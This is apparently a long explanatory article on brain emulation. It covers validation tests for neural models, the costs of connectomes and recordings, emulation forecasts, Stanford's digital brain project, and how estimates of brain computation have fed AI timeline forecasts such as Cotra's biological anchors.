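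But Aldarondo's team also compared the network with recordings from real rats' brains, taken in the motor cortex and in part of the striatum, a deeper structure involved in controlling movement. The network's activity predicted the activity of the real neurons better than any feature of the rats' movements did. Neurons in these regions tend to fire in time with movement, so any model that moves like a rat will have some activity that resembles theirs. The comparison is demanding because the virtual rat's network had to contain more than that to predict better than the movements did.

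The likely explanation is that the network and the brain solve the same problem, which engineers call inverse dynamics. In The Decoder's example, a person reaching for a cup of coffee has to turn the path the hand should take into commands for the muscles. The forces needed depend on where the arm is and how fast it is moving, so they can't be read directly off the path. The virtual rat had to learn this calculation to control its body. The random variation in its network also predicted how variable the rats' neurons were during different behaviours.

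Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues (2025) reported in *Author Correction* that a bug in their analysis had removed some spikes and led them to exclude many good recordings. After they fixed the bug, the number of neurons rose from 1,249 to 2,654 in the striatum and from 843 to 1,177 in the motor cortex. The findings did not change, and the effects were of similar size.

The results support a claim about what these regions calculate, but they leave open how the cells do it. The virtual rat's network does not use a rat's wiring, so it is not a copy of a rat's brain.

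*Biomimetic model of corticostriatal micro-assemblies discovers a neural code* (Pathak, Brincat and colleagues, 2025) started from the biology instead. Its model has no body, but it learns to sort patterns of dots into two categories, a task that researchers had given to macaques. The model combines small circuits of excitatory and inhibitory neurons into a simplified cortex, striatum and brainstem. Another group of cells releases bursts of acetylcholine, a neuromodulator. Early in learning, these bursts make the model's choices more variable, so it tries different answers. As it improves, the cortex and striatum learn to suppress the bursts.

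The team used no animal data to train the model, which learned the task from its own attempts. According to an account from MIT's Picower Institute, where one of the authors works, the model improved as unevenly as the animals had, and rhythms in its cortex and striatum became more synchronised as it learned, as they do in real brains. The match in rhythms is only partly independent of the model's design, because the team had revised the model until it met known constraints, including some on how rhythms synchronise neurons.

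A more impressive result concerns the roughly 20 percent of the model's neurons whose activity predicted that it was about to make a mistake. The researchers first thought these "incongruent" neurons were a quirk of the model, but then they found similar neurons in the macaque recordings, which Hodžić dates to 2014 in *Computational model discovers new types of neurons hidden in decade-old dataset*. The researchers could not have built the model to produce these neurons, because nobody had noticed them before.

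It would still be useful for an independent group to repeat the analysis, especially as several members of the team have founded a company to develop the model's medical uses. A much simpler network might also contain neurons that favour the wrong category just before an error. If it did, the discovery would be just as real, but it would be weaker evidence for the biological detail.

### Tests that could tell a right model from a wrong one

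A reviewer of the sphinx model asked how the researchers would have known it was useless if they had not built it to be absurd. If they had used a fly's connectome, connected the sensors properly and trained only the decoder, the walking would have looked just as good.

They could start by comparing the model's neurons with recordings they did not use to build or fit it. Zanichelli and colleagues, including Shiu, report that the field now has its first standard benchmarks of this kind. A model receives past recordings and the connectome and must predict what the neurons do next. But this may not be enough. The sphinx's neurons fired rhythmically because the legs drove them, and a wrong model of a fly could match some real neurons for the same reason.

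Silencing neurons is a harder test. Sourmpis, Petersen and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations*, using two simulated circuits whose wiring they knew. Each circuit had two areas, A and B, with 250 neurons in each area. Signals ran only from A to B in one circuit and in both directions in the other. The team adjusted the circuits so that their undisturbed activity was nearly identical. In each circuit, both areas became active after a stimulus in about half the trials and stayed quiet in the rest.

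The researchers then trained networks to reproduce recordings from these circuits. Some were generic networks of the usual kind. Others had biological constraints: their neurons spiked, each neuron could either excite or inhibit others but not both, inhibitory neurons connected only within their own area, and connections between areas were sparse. Finally they disturbed area B, which they had not done during training, and compared what happened in area A. These are the errors for the one-way circuit, where lower is better:

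| Network | Undisturbed trials | Area B disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 0.16 | 1.15 |
| Biological constraints | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Constraints, but neurons can both excite and inhibit | 0.18 | 0.86 |
| Constraints, but no spikes | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The generic network was the most accurate on undisturbed trials and one of the least accurate once the researchers interfered. When they silenced its area B, area A became active in every trial, although B has no effect on A in the real circuit. Some of the individual errors are very uncertain, but the constrained networks did better than the generic ones after interference in both circuits. Sourmpis and colleagues found the same reversal in recordings from mice.

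The test also helped show which details were worth including. Separating excitatory from inhibitory neurons mattered a lot. Removing the spikes did no harm in this circuit, though it seemed to make the predictions somewhat worse in the two-way circuit.

Applying this test to Eon's fly would require choosing the neurons carefully. Silencing DNa02 in the model would weaken the simulated fly's turning, but only because Eon connected that cell to the steering. A fair test would silence a cell several connections upstream, whose role nobody had used to build the model, then silence the same cell in living flies. Shiu's team did something similar with the brain model alone when they activated neurons and predicted which would lift the proboscis.

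Behaviour is better evidence when the situation is new and the animal has to choose. Researchers could put dust on the fly's antennae while it is eating, or mix something bitter into the sugar. They could also offer it more sugar after it has eaten its fill, when a living fly would lose interest in a way that a model without hunger could not. Tripping the virtual fly would be less informative, because a good recovery would be the work of the controllers rather than the brain model.

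Researchers should repeat each of these tests with a shuffled connectome, keeping the body, controllers and environment the same. If they use a trained decoder, they should retrain it for the shuffled connectome. If the shuffled connectome does as well as the original, the test provides no evidence that the wiring is right.

Carboncopies wants an emulation's neurons to show the same patterns of activity as a living fly's, both during a task and when the fly is doing nothing in particular. Among other things, it would check whether the model has the same internal compass, a group of neurons that tracks which way the fly is facing. For an upload of one particular fly, it would also ask whether the model has that fly's memories. Someone studying how flies feed would not need such a close match.

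### What someone who only wants capable AI needs to test

An engineer who wants a robot to walk doesn't need to compare its controller with living neurons. If the sphinx's controller worked in a real machine, the machine's owner would have no reason to care that part of it came from a worm. Carboncopies likewise counts a reinforcement-learning system as successful if it gets through a maze efficiently, whatever its internal workings look like.

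The engineer still needs to test the robot in situations that were not part of its training, because it will have to work in them. Swapping the connectome for a random network could also be worthwhile, because there is no need to pay for a connectome if the robot walks just as well without one.

The tests of the brain model matter more to a developer who sees a fly as the first step towards a human-level system. Eon's fly could walk because it used controllers already trained to walk, so its walking gives no reason to expect that a larger brain model built the same way could think. A trained controller that supplied a person's reasoning, as these controllers supplied the fly's walking, would already be human-level AI.

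## How long the brain emulation route would take

To emulate a brain, researchers have to map its wiring, record its activity, fit a model to both, run the model on a computer and test it against living animals. They are much closer to achieving some of these steps than others, and the work each step requires grows at a different rate from one species to the next. A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, and a person has about 1,200 times as many as a mouse.

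| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 140,000 | 70 million | 86 billion |
| Brain volume compared with a fly's | 1 | 10,000 | 30 million |
| Readings per second to record every neuron | 28 million | 14 billion | 17 trillion |
| Hardware for the simplest model | a gaming computer | about 20 GPUs | about 20,000 GPUs |
| Cost of a first connectome | about $14 million | low hundreds of millions of dollars | about $100 billion |

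The volumes come from *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the work by Zanichelli and colleagues. The other figures come from the essay that Maximilian Schons wrote for Asimov Press in 2026, or follow from it by multiplication. The fly's price is based on $100 per neuron, the recent rate for small animals, and the number of readings is based on 200 per second from each neuron.

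Imaging and storage grow with volume, because a microscope has to cover all the tissue. Between mouse and human that means a factor of about 3,000, which is more than the increase in neurons. Proofreading, in which people correct the software's tracing of each cell, grows with both the number of neurons and their size. A person needs 20 to 30 minutes to check a fly neuron, but 40 hours or more to check a mouse neuron with its longer and more numerous branches. From fly to mouse, the work therefore grows by a factor of

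$$500 \times \frac{40 \text{ hours}}{25 \text{ minutes}} \approx 48{,}000$$

If each neuron takes 40 hours of work, 70 million neurons would keep 1.4 million people busy for a year. Other tasks hardly grow with the size of the brain. Once researchers have written a good tracing program or worked out a learning rule, they can use it on a larger brain, provided the larger brain works the same way.

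### The price of a mouse connectome

According to Schons, the Wellcome Trust, a British charity that funds medical research, estimated in 2023 that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years. It expected 20 electron microscopes to run continuously for about five years and produce some 500 petabytes of images, at a cost of $200–300 million. Proofreading would cost another $7–21 billion, more than 95 percent of the total. The estimate seems to have assumed that proofreading would become cheaper, since it allows only $100–300 per neuron. Schons puts the current price for rodents at about $1,000 per neuron, or $70 billion for a mouse.

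Schons now thinks a mouse connectome is possible in about five years for $100 million, or about $1.40 per neuron. He attributes this to three advances.

Expansion microscopy swells the tissue so that researchers can use light microscopes instead of electron microscopes. Without the swelling, light microscopes cannot distinguish objects less than about 200 nanometres apart, and many of the structures that matter are 10 or 20 times smaller.

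E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, has developed protein "barcodes" that make neurons easier to tell apart. Each neuron produces its own combination of marker proteins, which researchers stain in different colours. Twenty such proteins, each either present or absent, would give about a million combinations, so two neighbouring neurons would seldom match. When an axon disappears in one image and reappears in another, software can use the barcode to join the pieces.

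PATHFINDER, a program from Google Research, improves the tracing of neurons in ordinary grey images. It was trained on thousands of neurons that people had checked. Before joining two fragments, it scores how much the result would look like a real neuron and rejects implausible joins. Schons says this reduces human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

Nobody has yet used any of these methods to map a whole mouse brain. Researchers have tested expansion microscopy widely since 2015. But LICONN, one of the best demonstrations of tracing every neuron in expanded tissue, covered only about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and a mouse brain is around half a million times larger. Barcoding is the least proven of the three, because the barcodes would have to reach nearly every neuron. The cells also have to make the barcode proteins themselves, so a person would need to be given the genes for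 them while still alive.

The savings don't simply multiply, because PATHFINDER and barcoding are largely alternative solutions to the same problem. With PATHFINDER alone, Wellcome's proofreading bill would fall to between $90 million and $260 million. Adding Wellcome's original imaging costs brings the total to $290–560 million. For the total to fall to $100 million, the cheaper microscopes would have to work for a whole brain and people would have to do almost no proofreading. In the same essay, Schons estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and later ones tens of millions once the microscopes are paid for. His estimate for the first one is more plausible than $100 million.

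Five years also looks optimistic. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a project that aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. The NIH hopes to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. A well-funded project could move faster, but it would first have to build a production line, because none exists.

### Recording the activity

Recording brain activity may be a slower step than mapping. Schons compares 1980s electrodes, which could sample about five cells 200 times a second, with current microscopes, which can follow a million cells 20 times a second, or about 20 million readings a second. A complete recording would need 700 times as many readings a second for a mouse and 860,000 times as many for a person.

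According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the capacity to collect such data has grown about fivefold per decade. If that continued, recordings would reach the required rate for a mouse in about 40 years and for a person in about 85. Schons's two examples imply faster growth, nearly twelvefold per decade, which would shorten these times to roughly 26 and 55 years. Even these figures assume the trend can continue in large brains. Schons expects researchers to proceed without complete recordings, so his mouse and human forecasts depend on finding a reliable way to infer activity from wiring and molecules.

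The fly and the larval zebrafish are much easier. Researchers from Harvard, the Janelia research campus and Google recorded 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish larva as it responded to various tests, then scanned the same animal's brain with an electron microscope. The work took hundreds of attempts and has cost more than $10 million since 2019. Schons expects later datasets to be much cheaper. He thinks about $100 million would pay for enough of them, from several animals, to learn which kinds of data improve a model.

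Those results have to come before the expensive work on larger brains, because scanning destroys the brain. If a team scans a mouse brain and later finds that a receptor it did not stain for affects learning, it has to scan another mouse. With a human brain, the same mistake could waste billions of dollars. Researchers can build microscopes for the mouse while they are still testing the fly model, but they cannot safely decide what to measure with them until the tests are finished.

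### The forecasts

| Forecast | Target | Date | What would count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schons, 2026 | Fly or larval fish | 2029–2034 | An accurate, well-validated model |
| Eon Systems, 2026 | Mouse | Early 2028 | An emulation of all 70 million neurons |
| Schons, 2026 | Mouse | 2030s, or up to ten years later | A first "convincing" model |
| Schons, 2026 | Human | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | A first model of a human brain, not of a particular person |
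| Anders Sandberg, 2014 | Human | About a 50 percent chance by 2064 | The scanning, neuroscience and computing all ready |

Schons estimates that emulating a mouse brain would cost about $1 billion and a human brain tens of billions, and says the mouse could easily cost ten times as much. With his error bars, his human forecast runs from the late 2040s to the late 2090s, so quoting only the early date would be misleading. His budget also assumes that mapping becomes much cheaper. He estimates that at current equipment prices the first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion, more than he allows for the whole emulation.

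In May 2026 the Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, also gave three to eight years for the fly and zebrafish and "a few decades" for the human. The institute was reporting on the 2025 survey, which Schons led and one of the institute's scientists co-wrote, so this is not independent support for him.

Sandberg, a co-author of the 2008 roadmap, instead built a Monte Carlo model, which repeatedly picks random values from a range of assumptions and counts how often emulation becomes possible by each date. The method is useful for showing how uncertain the date is, but its median is only as reliable as the assumed ranges. By comparison, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that most central estimates for human-level AI fall in the 2030s, though a large survey of experts gave a median of 2047.

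Eon's forecast is the hardest to accept. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that the company planned to emulate a mouse brain within two years. Gizmodo's *Could this AI simulated brain lead to human mind uploading* contrasted this with the nine years researchers had spent mapping a mouse's visual system. That work was almost certainly the MICrONS project, which covered only a cubic millimetre of the mouse's brain, about one part in 500. The project's proofreading was still unfinished when Schons wrote.

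Eon could produce a model by 2028 if it guessed most of the wiring, or if a virtual mouse that walked using trained controllers were enough. Researchers can already run networks with more neurons than a mouse has. But a model that met Schons's standard would need a wiring map, which doesn't exist yet, and a way to fill in recordings that researchers can't take. Two years is very unlikely to be enough for both. Researchers have also been too optimistic before, as Markram was in 2009.

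### People and money

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts worldwide funding for basic neuroscience over the past two decades at about $0.5 billion a year, about 1 percent of the annual NIH budget, split among many small grants. The fly project that Schons proposes would cost a fifth of one year's funding, and a $30 billion human emulation would cost 60 years' worth.

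More money would help, especially with microscopy and proofreading, because more of that work could be done at once. It would do less at first to increase the number of skilled staff, because learning to prepare brain tissue and record from living animals takes years of practice. Zanichelli and colleagues want dedicated research organisations and companies to take on the large engineering jobs, which rarely suit a university laboratory with a few students and a three-year grant.

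### What very capable AI could speed up

AI already helps with tracing, and Schons expects it to speed up some other steps a great deal. But he doubts that these gains will multiply, because emulation requires dozens of steps that depend on one another, many of them in a laboratory. The effect is easy to calculate. If $T_p$ is the time that physical work takes and $T_d$ is the time spent on design and analysis, which AI does $s$ times faster, the total is

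$$T = T_p + \frac{T_d}{s}$$

Suppose a hypothetical 20-year project needs 5 years of physical work and 15 years of design and analysis. If AI did the design and analysis 100 times faster, the project would take just over 5 years. Making AI 1,000 times faster than the original pace would save only another seven weeks. AI might also design quicker experiments, which would reduce $T_p$, but chemical reactions and learning in mice would still take time.

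*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, an essay published online in 2026, applies this reasoning to a world that already has superhuman AI. It concludes that a human emulation could follow several years after AI reaches human level, but probably not several months after. The author wrote it with Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic. According to the author, the ideas are their own, but Claude wrote most of the appendices, which contain many of the cost estimates.

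The estimate assumes that tracing and proofreading will take almost no time with AI. Fixing, swelling and staining the tissue would still take at least several weeks. Researchers would also need to learn how synapses change over hours and days, perhaps by growing neurons in dishes, where they take one to three months to mature. Then they would have to test the whole process on mice before trying it on a human brain. The estimated total is about six months if nearly everything works the first time, or more realistically over a year.

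It uses the 2025 report's estimates of the number of people in the field, the annual funding and the computing power needed for a five-compartment model, although Claude thought funding of $2–4 billion a year was more plausible. It estimates that one emulation would need only 10,000 to 40,000 H100 chips, compared with about 209,000 in the report, mainly because it assumes the emulation updates synapses only when spikes arrive. All but the highest figure in that range also depend on the model being able to discard many of its weakest synapses, which nobody has tested in a model like this.

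Its scanning estimate is more doubtful. At the speed researchers have achieved with LICONN, scanning a human brain would take about 900,000 microscope-years. The paper's estimate of 16,000 assumes that a faster type of microscope, which does not yet show enough detail, can be combined with LICONN's method of preparing tissue. Even then, scanning a brain in a year would take 16,000 microscopes, and the world makes only a few hundred comparable ones annually.

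A year is therefore better read as a minimum than a forecast. Testing could easily take longer, because AI cannot speed up an animal's life. To check whether a model of a mouse still learns correctly after six months, researchers have to observe a real mouse for six months. The author wants an emulation that copies a particular person and keeps working for a useful length of time. A generic model might need less testing, but researchers would still have to check that it learned as people do.

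### Stanford's digital twin

A project that Stanford University announced on 2 November 2026 would avoid most of these steps. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), researchers plan to scan roughly 100 people over five years, collect about 14,000 hours of data, and train an AI model on it. The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding the project, but Stanford would not disclose the amount. The article noted that questions remained about whether the project was feasible or scientifically useful.

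Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) describes ten rounds of experiments, each adding another kind of mental activity to the project's model. Participants will watch and listen to scenes, pay attention to parts of them, answer questions from memory and describe what they experienced. They will do this in two kinds of scanner, one after the other. A powerful MRI machine locates changes in blood oxygen and flow to within about a millimetre, and wearable sensors track the brain's magnetic fields to within about a millisecond. The team will then test the model's predictions on new conditions and on other groups' data, and compare them with those of simpler models.

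Stanford is giving up a huge amount of detail to study whole, living human brains. MRI would give roughly one value for the approximately 16,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of cortex. The magnetic sensors also track timing well, but many different patterns of activity inside the head can produce the same field outside it. Zanichelli and colleagues gave such methods little space in their survey because these methods are too coarse for emulation.

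The Stanford team hopes to recover some of this detail with a model that must match where activity occurs, when it occurs and what the person does. Its "super-resolution" hypothesis is that such a model will describe brain activity more finely than either scanner can, perhaps rivaling recordings from inside the brain. The virtual rat gives some reason to take this seriously, although its network did not recover a real rat's wiring. However, two neurons that fire five times each have the same average as two that fire zero and ten times, so a model can't determine from the data alone which pair is right.

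The project also uses the term "digital twin" loosely. The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem* describes a review by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues, who reserve the term for a model of one living person, updated as that person changes. Stanford plans to train a shared model across many people, although its data will average about 140 hours per person, which may be enough to adjust the model to each participant. Zhang's team suggests combining detailed maps of small samples with statistical estimates for larger areas and scans of the whole brain. This would keep more of the biology, but the model would still rely on guesses for most of the connections.

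Stanford's project mostly replaces the goal of emulating a brain with that of predicting its scans. A model can predict scans very well without reproducing the causes of the activity, and such a model could still help doctors or supply AI developers with a new kind of training data. It would shorten the emulation route only if the super-resolution hypothesis proved true, because researchers could then infer some of the activity that they cannot record in large brains. They could test the hypothesis on patients who already have electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their epilepsy. If the model could predict when individual neurons fired, without training on any electrode recordings, it might replace part of the recording step, but an emulation would still need the connectome.

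## What the comparison with brains implies for machine-learning timelines

Human brain emulation may be decades away, but estimates of the brain's computing power have influenced forecasts for machine learning since the 1980s. The idea is that if researchers know roughly how much computation a brain does, they can work out when machines will match it. Trends in computing power are also much easier to extrapolate than trends in ideas.

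### Moravec and Kurzweil

Hans Moravec made a well-known early comparison between brains and computers in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated how much arithmetic a computer would need to do the work of the retina, the best-understood part of the nervous system at the time, and scaled this up to get 10^13 operations per second for a whole brain. If computers kept improving at the same rate, he wrote, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

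Supercomputers passed that speed before 2010, but none came close to human intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) treats Moravec's sentence as a failed forecast of human-level AI in about 2010. That may be unfair, because the sentence was about hardware, and some readers think he expected the intelligence to arrive between 2010 and 2030.

In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10^16 operations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it in 2023. Nvidia's H100 chip, which cost far more than $1,000 in 2023, reaches only about a 300th of that rate in ordinary arithmetic. Yet by 2023 language models could hold conversations and write programs, so AI gained these abilities before $1,000 computers reached the speed Kurzweil predicted.

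Both men asked how fast a machine must be to run a mind. They left out the computation needed to train it, which for a modern AI system is far more than the computation needed to answer a question.

### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to include the cost of training. The foundation had asked her when human-level AI would arrive, according to *Biological Anchors*, a later summary of the debate. Her draft report estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) explains the report's structure. Because Cotra defined the model by its effects, her date is not strictly a forecast for human-level AI, though people often treat it as one.

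Cotra took the brain as proof that some amount of training can produce general intelligence. But it is unclear what should count as the brain's training, so she weighted six possible answers, which she called anchors. The figures below are for training compute and assume 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | Basis of the estimate | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's activity from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
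| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^32 | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like computing, with one parameter per byte of the genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10^37 | 20% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

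The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low. For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that about 10^21 creatures were alive at any time, each doing as much computation as a nematode worm.

The calculation for the three horizon anchors is, in simplified form,

$$C = F \times H \times D$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, and $F$ is the number of operations the model needs to process as much information as a person takes in during one second. The horizon $H$ is how many of these seconds it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse, and $D$ is the number of times the model must be tested this way. If $F$ is 10^16, ten times Carlsmith's figure for the brain, and $H$ is 30,000 seconds, or about eight hours, the medium-horizon anchor corresponds to roughly 10^14 tests.

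Cotra considered the largest source of uncertainty to be the horizon, which is how long a model must work before it gets feedback it can learn from. The horizon is short if a model can learn to run a year-long project from feedback on each email. If it can learn only from whether the project succeeded, training takes millions of times more computation.

She then estimated when developers could afford these amounts of computation. She assumed that the computation needed would halve every two to three years as algorithms improved, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that from 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1 percent of the largest country's GDP.

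Cotra estimated an 8 percent chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid implying too much precision. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* notes that her median was 2040 under more aggressive assumptions and 2090 under more conservative ones. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, called her method the best available for producing a best guess. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to about 2040.

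### A lifetime of computation

The lifetime anchor is the easiest one to check. Carlsmith's central figure for the brain is 10^15 FLOP/s, and a person aged 32 has lived for about a billion seconds, so

$$10^{15} \text{ FLOP/s} \times 10^{9} \text{ s} = 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

Cotra thought 10^24 FLOP was much too low and put her median 10,000 times higher. One reason was that human technology is usually less efficient than its counterpart in nature. Another was that if that much computation were enough, a program like AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play the video game StarCraft, might already have been transformative, and investors would probably have noticed.

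Developers have since trained models with far more than 10^24 FLOP. Google used about 2.5 × 10^24 for its language model PaLM in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4 in 2025, or 500 lifetimes at Carlsmith's figure, and Grok 4 still could not do everything a person can. The comparison cannot show why. A brain may learn far more from each operation than current training methods do, or it may perform many more than 10^15 useful operations per second, in which case Grok 4's training may have used less than one lifetime's worth of computation.

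Now take the much higher figure of 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, which Zanichelli and colleagues calculated for simulating a brain with five compartments in each neuron. A lifetime then comes to 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP, which is 14,000 times as much as before and 28 times the estimate for Grok 4. If the training compute of the largest models grows fivefold each year, the time needed to make up the difference between the two lifetimes is

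$$\frac{\ln 14{,}000}{\ln 5} \approx 5.9 \text{ years}$$

So a huge disagreement about biological detail would change the date of this anchor by only about six years, and complicated neurons need not put human-level AI off by generations. But the six-year figure depends on very fast growth in computation, much of which comes from companies spending more each year. If spending stopped rising and computation only became cheaper at the rate Cotra assumed, a 14,000-fold increase would take about 34 years.

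The higher figure is also only the compute needed to simulate a brain's electrical activity. A developer who uses 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP to train a language model will not necessarily get a model that has learned what a person learns in 32 years. The six years also can't be used to predict when brain emulation will arrive, because faster chips don't supply the missing measurements of real brains.

### Does the comparison fix a date?

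Yudkowsky thinks comparisons with the brain's computation are no use for predicting when human-level AI will arrive. He points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will match people once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because brains and chips use energy too differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people take the computational comparison seriously only because they know less about how brains compute than about how brains use energy.

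One difference Yudkowsky describes between brains and computers is speed. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times per second, so a brain has to recognise a face in roughly 100 steps, with vast numbers of neurons working at once. A chip can do billions of steps one after another, and some tasks take far less computation that way. He is therefore confident that someone who really understood intelligence could build a human-level mind using less computation than a brain does.

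By his account, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Reliable graphs exist only for the first. Because knowledge mostly accumulates, he expected estimates like Cotra's to be too high, and he thought researchers would find a route that needed less computing power than the one she described.

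He also applied her assumption about algorithms to the past. If algorithms had only been getting twice as efficient every two or three years, methods from before 2017 should have been able to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with about twice the computation, and he did not believe they could.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepted many of the criticisms. He agreed that developers would almost certainly not build transformative AI by brute-force trial and error in one giant training run, that a shortage of suitable training tasks could delay it, and that a new idea could speed it up. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he objected to the impression that Cotra had assumed modern machine learning would lead to transformative AI.

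Karnofsky defended the method on the grounds that it limits the range of reasonable dates. On Cotra's projections, developers in 2060 could afford training runs bigger than almost anyone thinks necessary, and by 2100 they could afford as much computation as all the animals in history have done. He thought it would be surprising if they still hadn't built transformative AI by then. He put the chance of it at 10 percent or more by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and two in three by 2100. He could understand an estimate of 25 or 75 percent for 2060, but not one far outside that range.

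This is a better use of the comparison, but the upper limit still holds only if developers know how to use that much computing power. Repeating evolution's computation would also require a simulated world in which intelligence helps creatures survive.

### What happened to the forecast

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, argues that Cotra was right about a lot. AI did improve largely because developers used more computation, and the improvement was steady enough to measure. Her date was wrong mainly because she underestimated progress in algorithms.

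The retrospective relies on a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions in a 2023 update of Cotra's model with data from Epoch AI. The important quantity is "effective compute", training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. The assumed growth rate was about 3.6-fold per year in both Cotra's report and the update, but the actual rate was 10.7-fold. Over five years, the assumed rate gives a 600-fold increase and the actual rate gives 140,000-fold.

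Algorithms had become about three times as efficient each year, whereas Cotra had expected an annual gain of about 30 percent. Her main evidence was a study that found the computation needed to match a 2012 image-recognition network had fallen 44-fold in seven years. That is an efficiency gain of about 70 percent a year, but she assumed a lower rate because she thought progress would be slower on a broader task. Later research found that the apparent rate can be ten times higher on hard tasks than on easy ones like matching that network. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model.

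When Crox put Epoch's figures into the updated model, it gave 2030. A rough calculation with Cotra's own anchors gives a similar date. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. This is well beyond the lifetime anchor, and Grok 4 did not transform the world, so Cotra was right to give that anchor little weight. The medium-horizon anchor is 250,000 times higher than Grok 4's effective compute. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, it would reach that anchor in just over five years, in late 2030. But the training run would need about 800 times as much actual computation as Grok 4's, which a company may be unable or unwilling to pay for.

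Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was probably too late, and his test of the past targeted the assumption that failed. So far, though, researchers have mostly kept training larger neural networks and have not found the very different route he expected. The retrospective considers his doubts about the whole method unproven. Correcting a few growth rates was enough to produce a date that looks plausible now, although he could fairly reply that nobody had those rates in 2020.

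The episode also shows that the forecast date depended little on neuroscience. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's FLOP/s moves the date by about one year, whereas replacing the growth rates moved it by two decades.

Karnofsky's claims about 2060 and 2100 can't be tested yet. He also had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 above 50 percent, but several current forecasts put it at least that high. In practice, the comparison did more to persuade sceptics that such AI might come this century than to rule out an early date.

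### Bees, mice and cats

People also compare AI systems with simpler animals. If machines already have the computing power of a mouse, the argument goes, they should have a mouse's abilities, and their progress from insect to mouse to cat would show how far away the human level is. Scaling Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s down in proportion to the number of neurons gives a rough idea of the amounts:

| Animal | Neurons | FLOP/s | Brains matched by one H100 |
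|---|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | about 1 million | 10^10 | about 6,000 |
| Mouse | 70 million | 8 × 10^11 | about 80 |
| Cat | about 1 billion | 10^13 | about 6 |
| Human | 86 billion | 10^15 | a fifteenth |

By this measure, a single H100 has enough computing power for all the foraging bees in a hive. Yet nobody has used one to build an artificial bee that can find flowers over unfamiliar ground, remember where they were, fly home in the wind and tell other bees the way, although the same kind of chip can run a language model that explains tax law. Yudkowsky made a similar point about Moravec's estimate. He wrote that if having as much computing power as a brain made it easy to match the brain, supercomputers should have been better at matching the vision and agility of spiders.

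Computing power limits what a machine can do, but what it does within that limit depends on its training. Developers have trillions of words of text for training language models, and nothing comparable for a bee's muscles and senses. They also have less reason to build an artificial bee, because it would earn far less than a system that writes software. Human-level AI may well arrive before anyone builds a convincing artificial bee.

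Comparing an AI system with one part of the brain is fairer, but it doesn't give consistent answers either. The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. If each has 1,000 synapses and the main language areas take up 6 percent of the cortex, those areas have about a trillion synapses. That looks like a good match for PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters and was fairly good with language. But the areas for hearing take up a similar share of the cortex, and OpenAI's Whisper came close to human accuracy at transcribing speech with fewer than 2 billion parameters. People use their hearing for much more than transcription, which may explain some of the difference. The match for language also disappears if each neuron has 10,000 synapses, as large brain simulations usually assume.

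An AI system's failure to behave like a mouse is weak evidence that human-level AI is far off, and a chip with the computing power of six cats is equally weak evidence that it is near. It would be more informative to compare how much experience and computation an animal and a machine each need to learn one ability, such as recognising objects from new angles.

### Current forecasts

Most of today's forecasts don't use a brain comparison directly. The ones below differ greatly in what they count as success.

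| Forecast | What must happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers, 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
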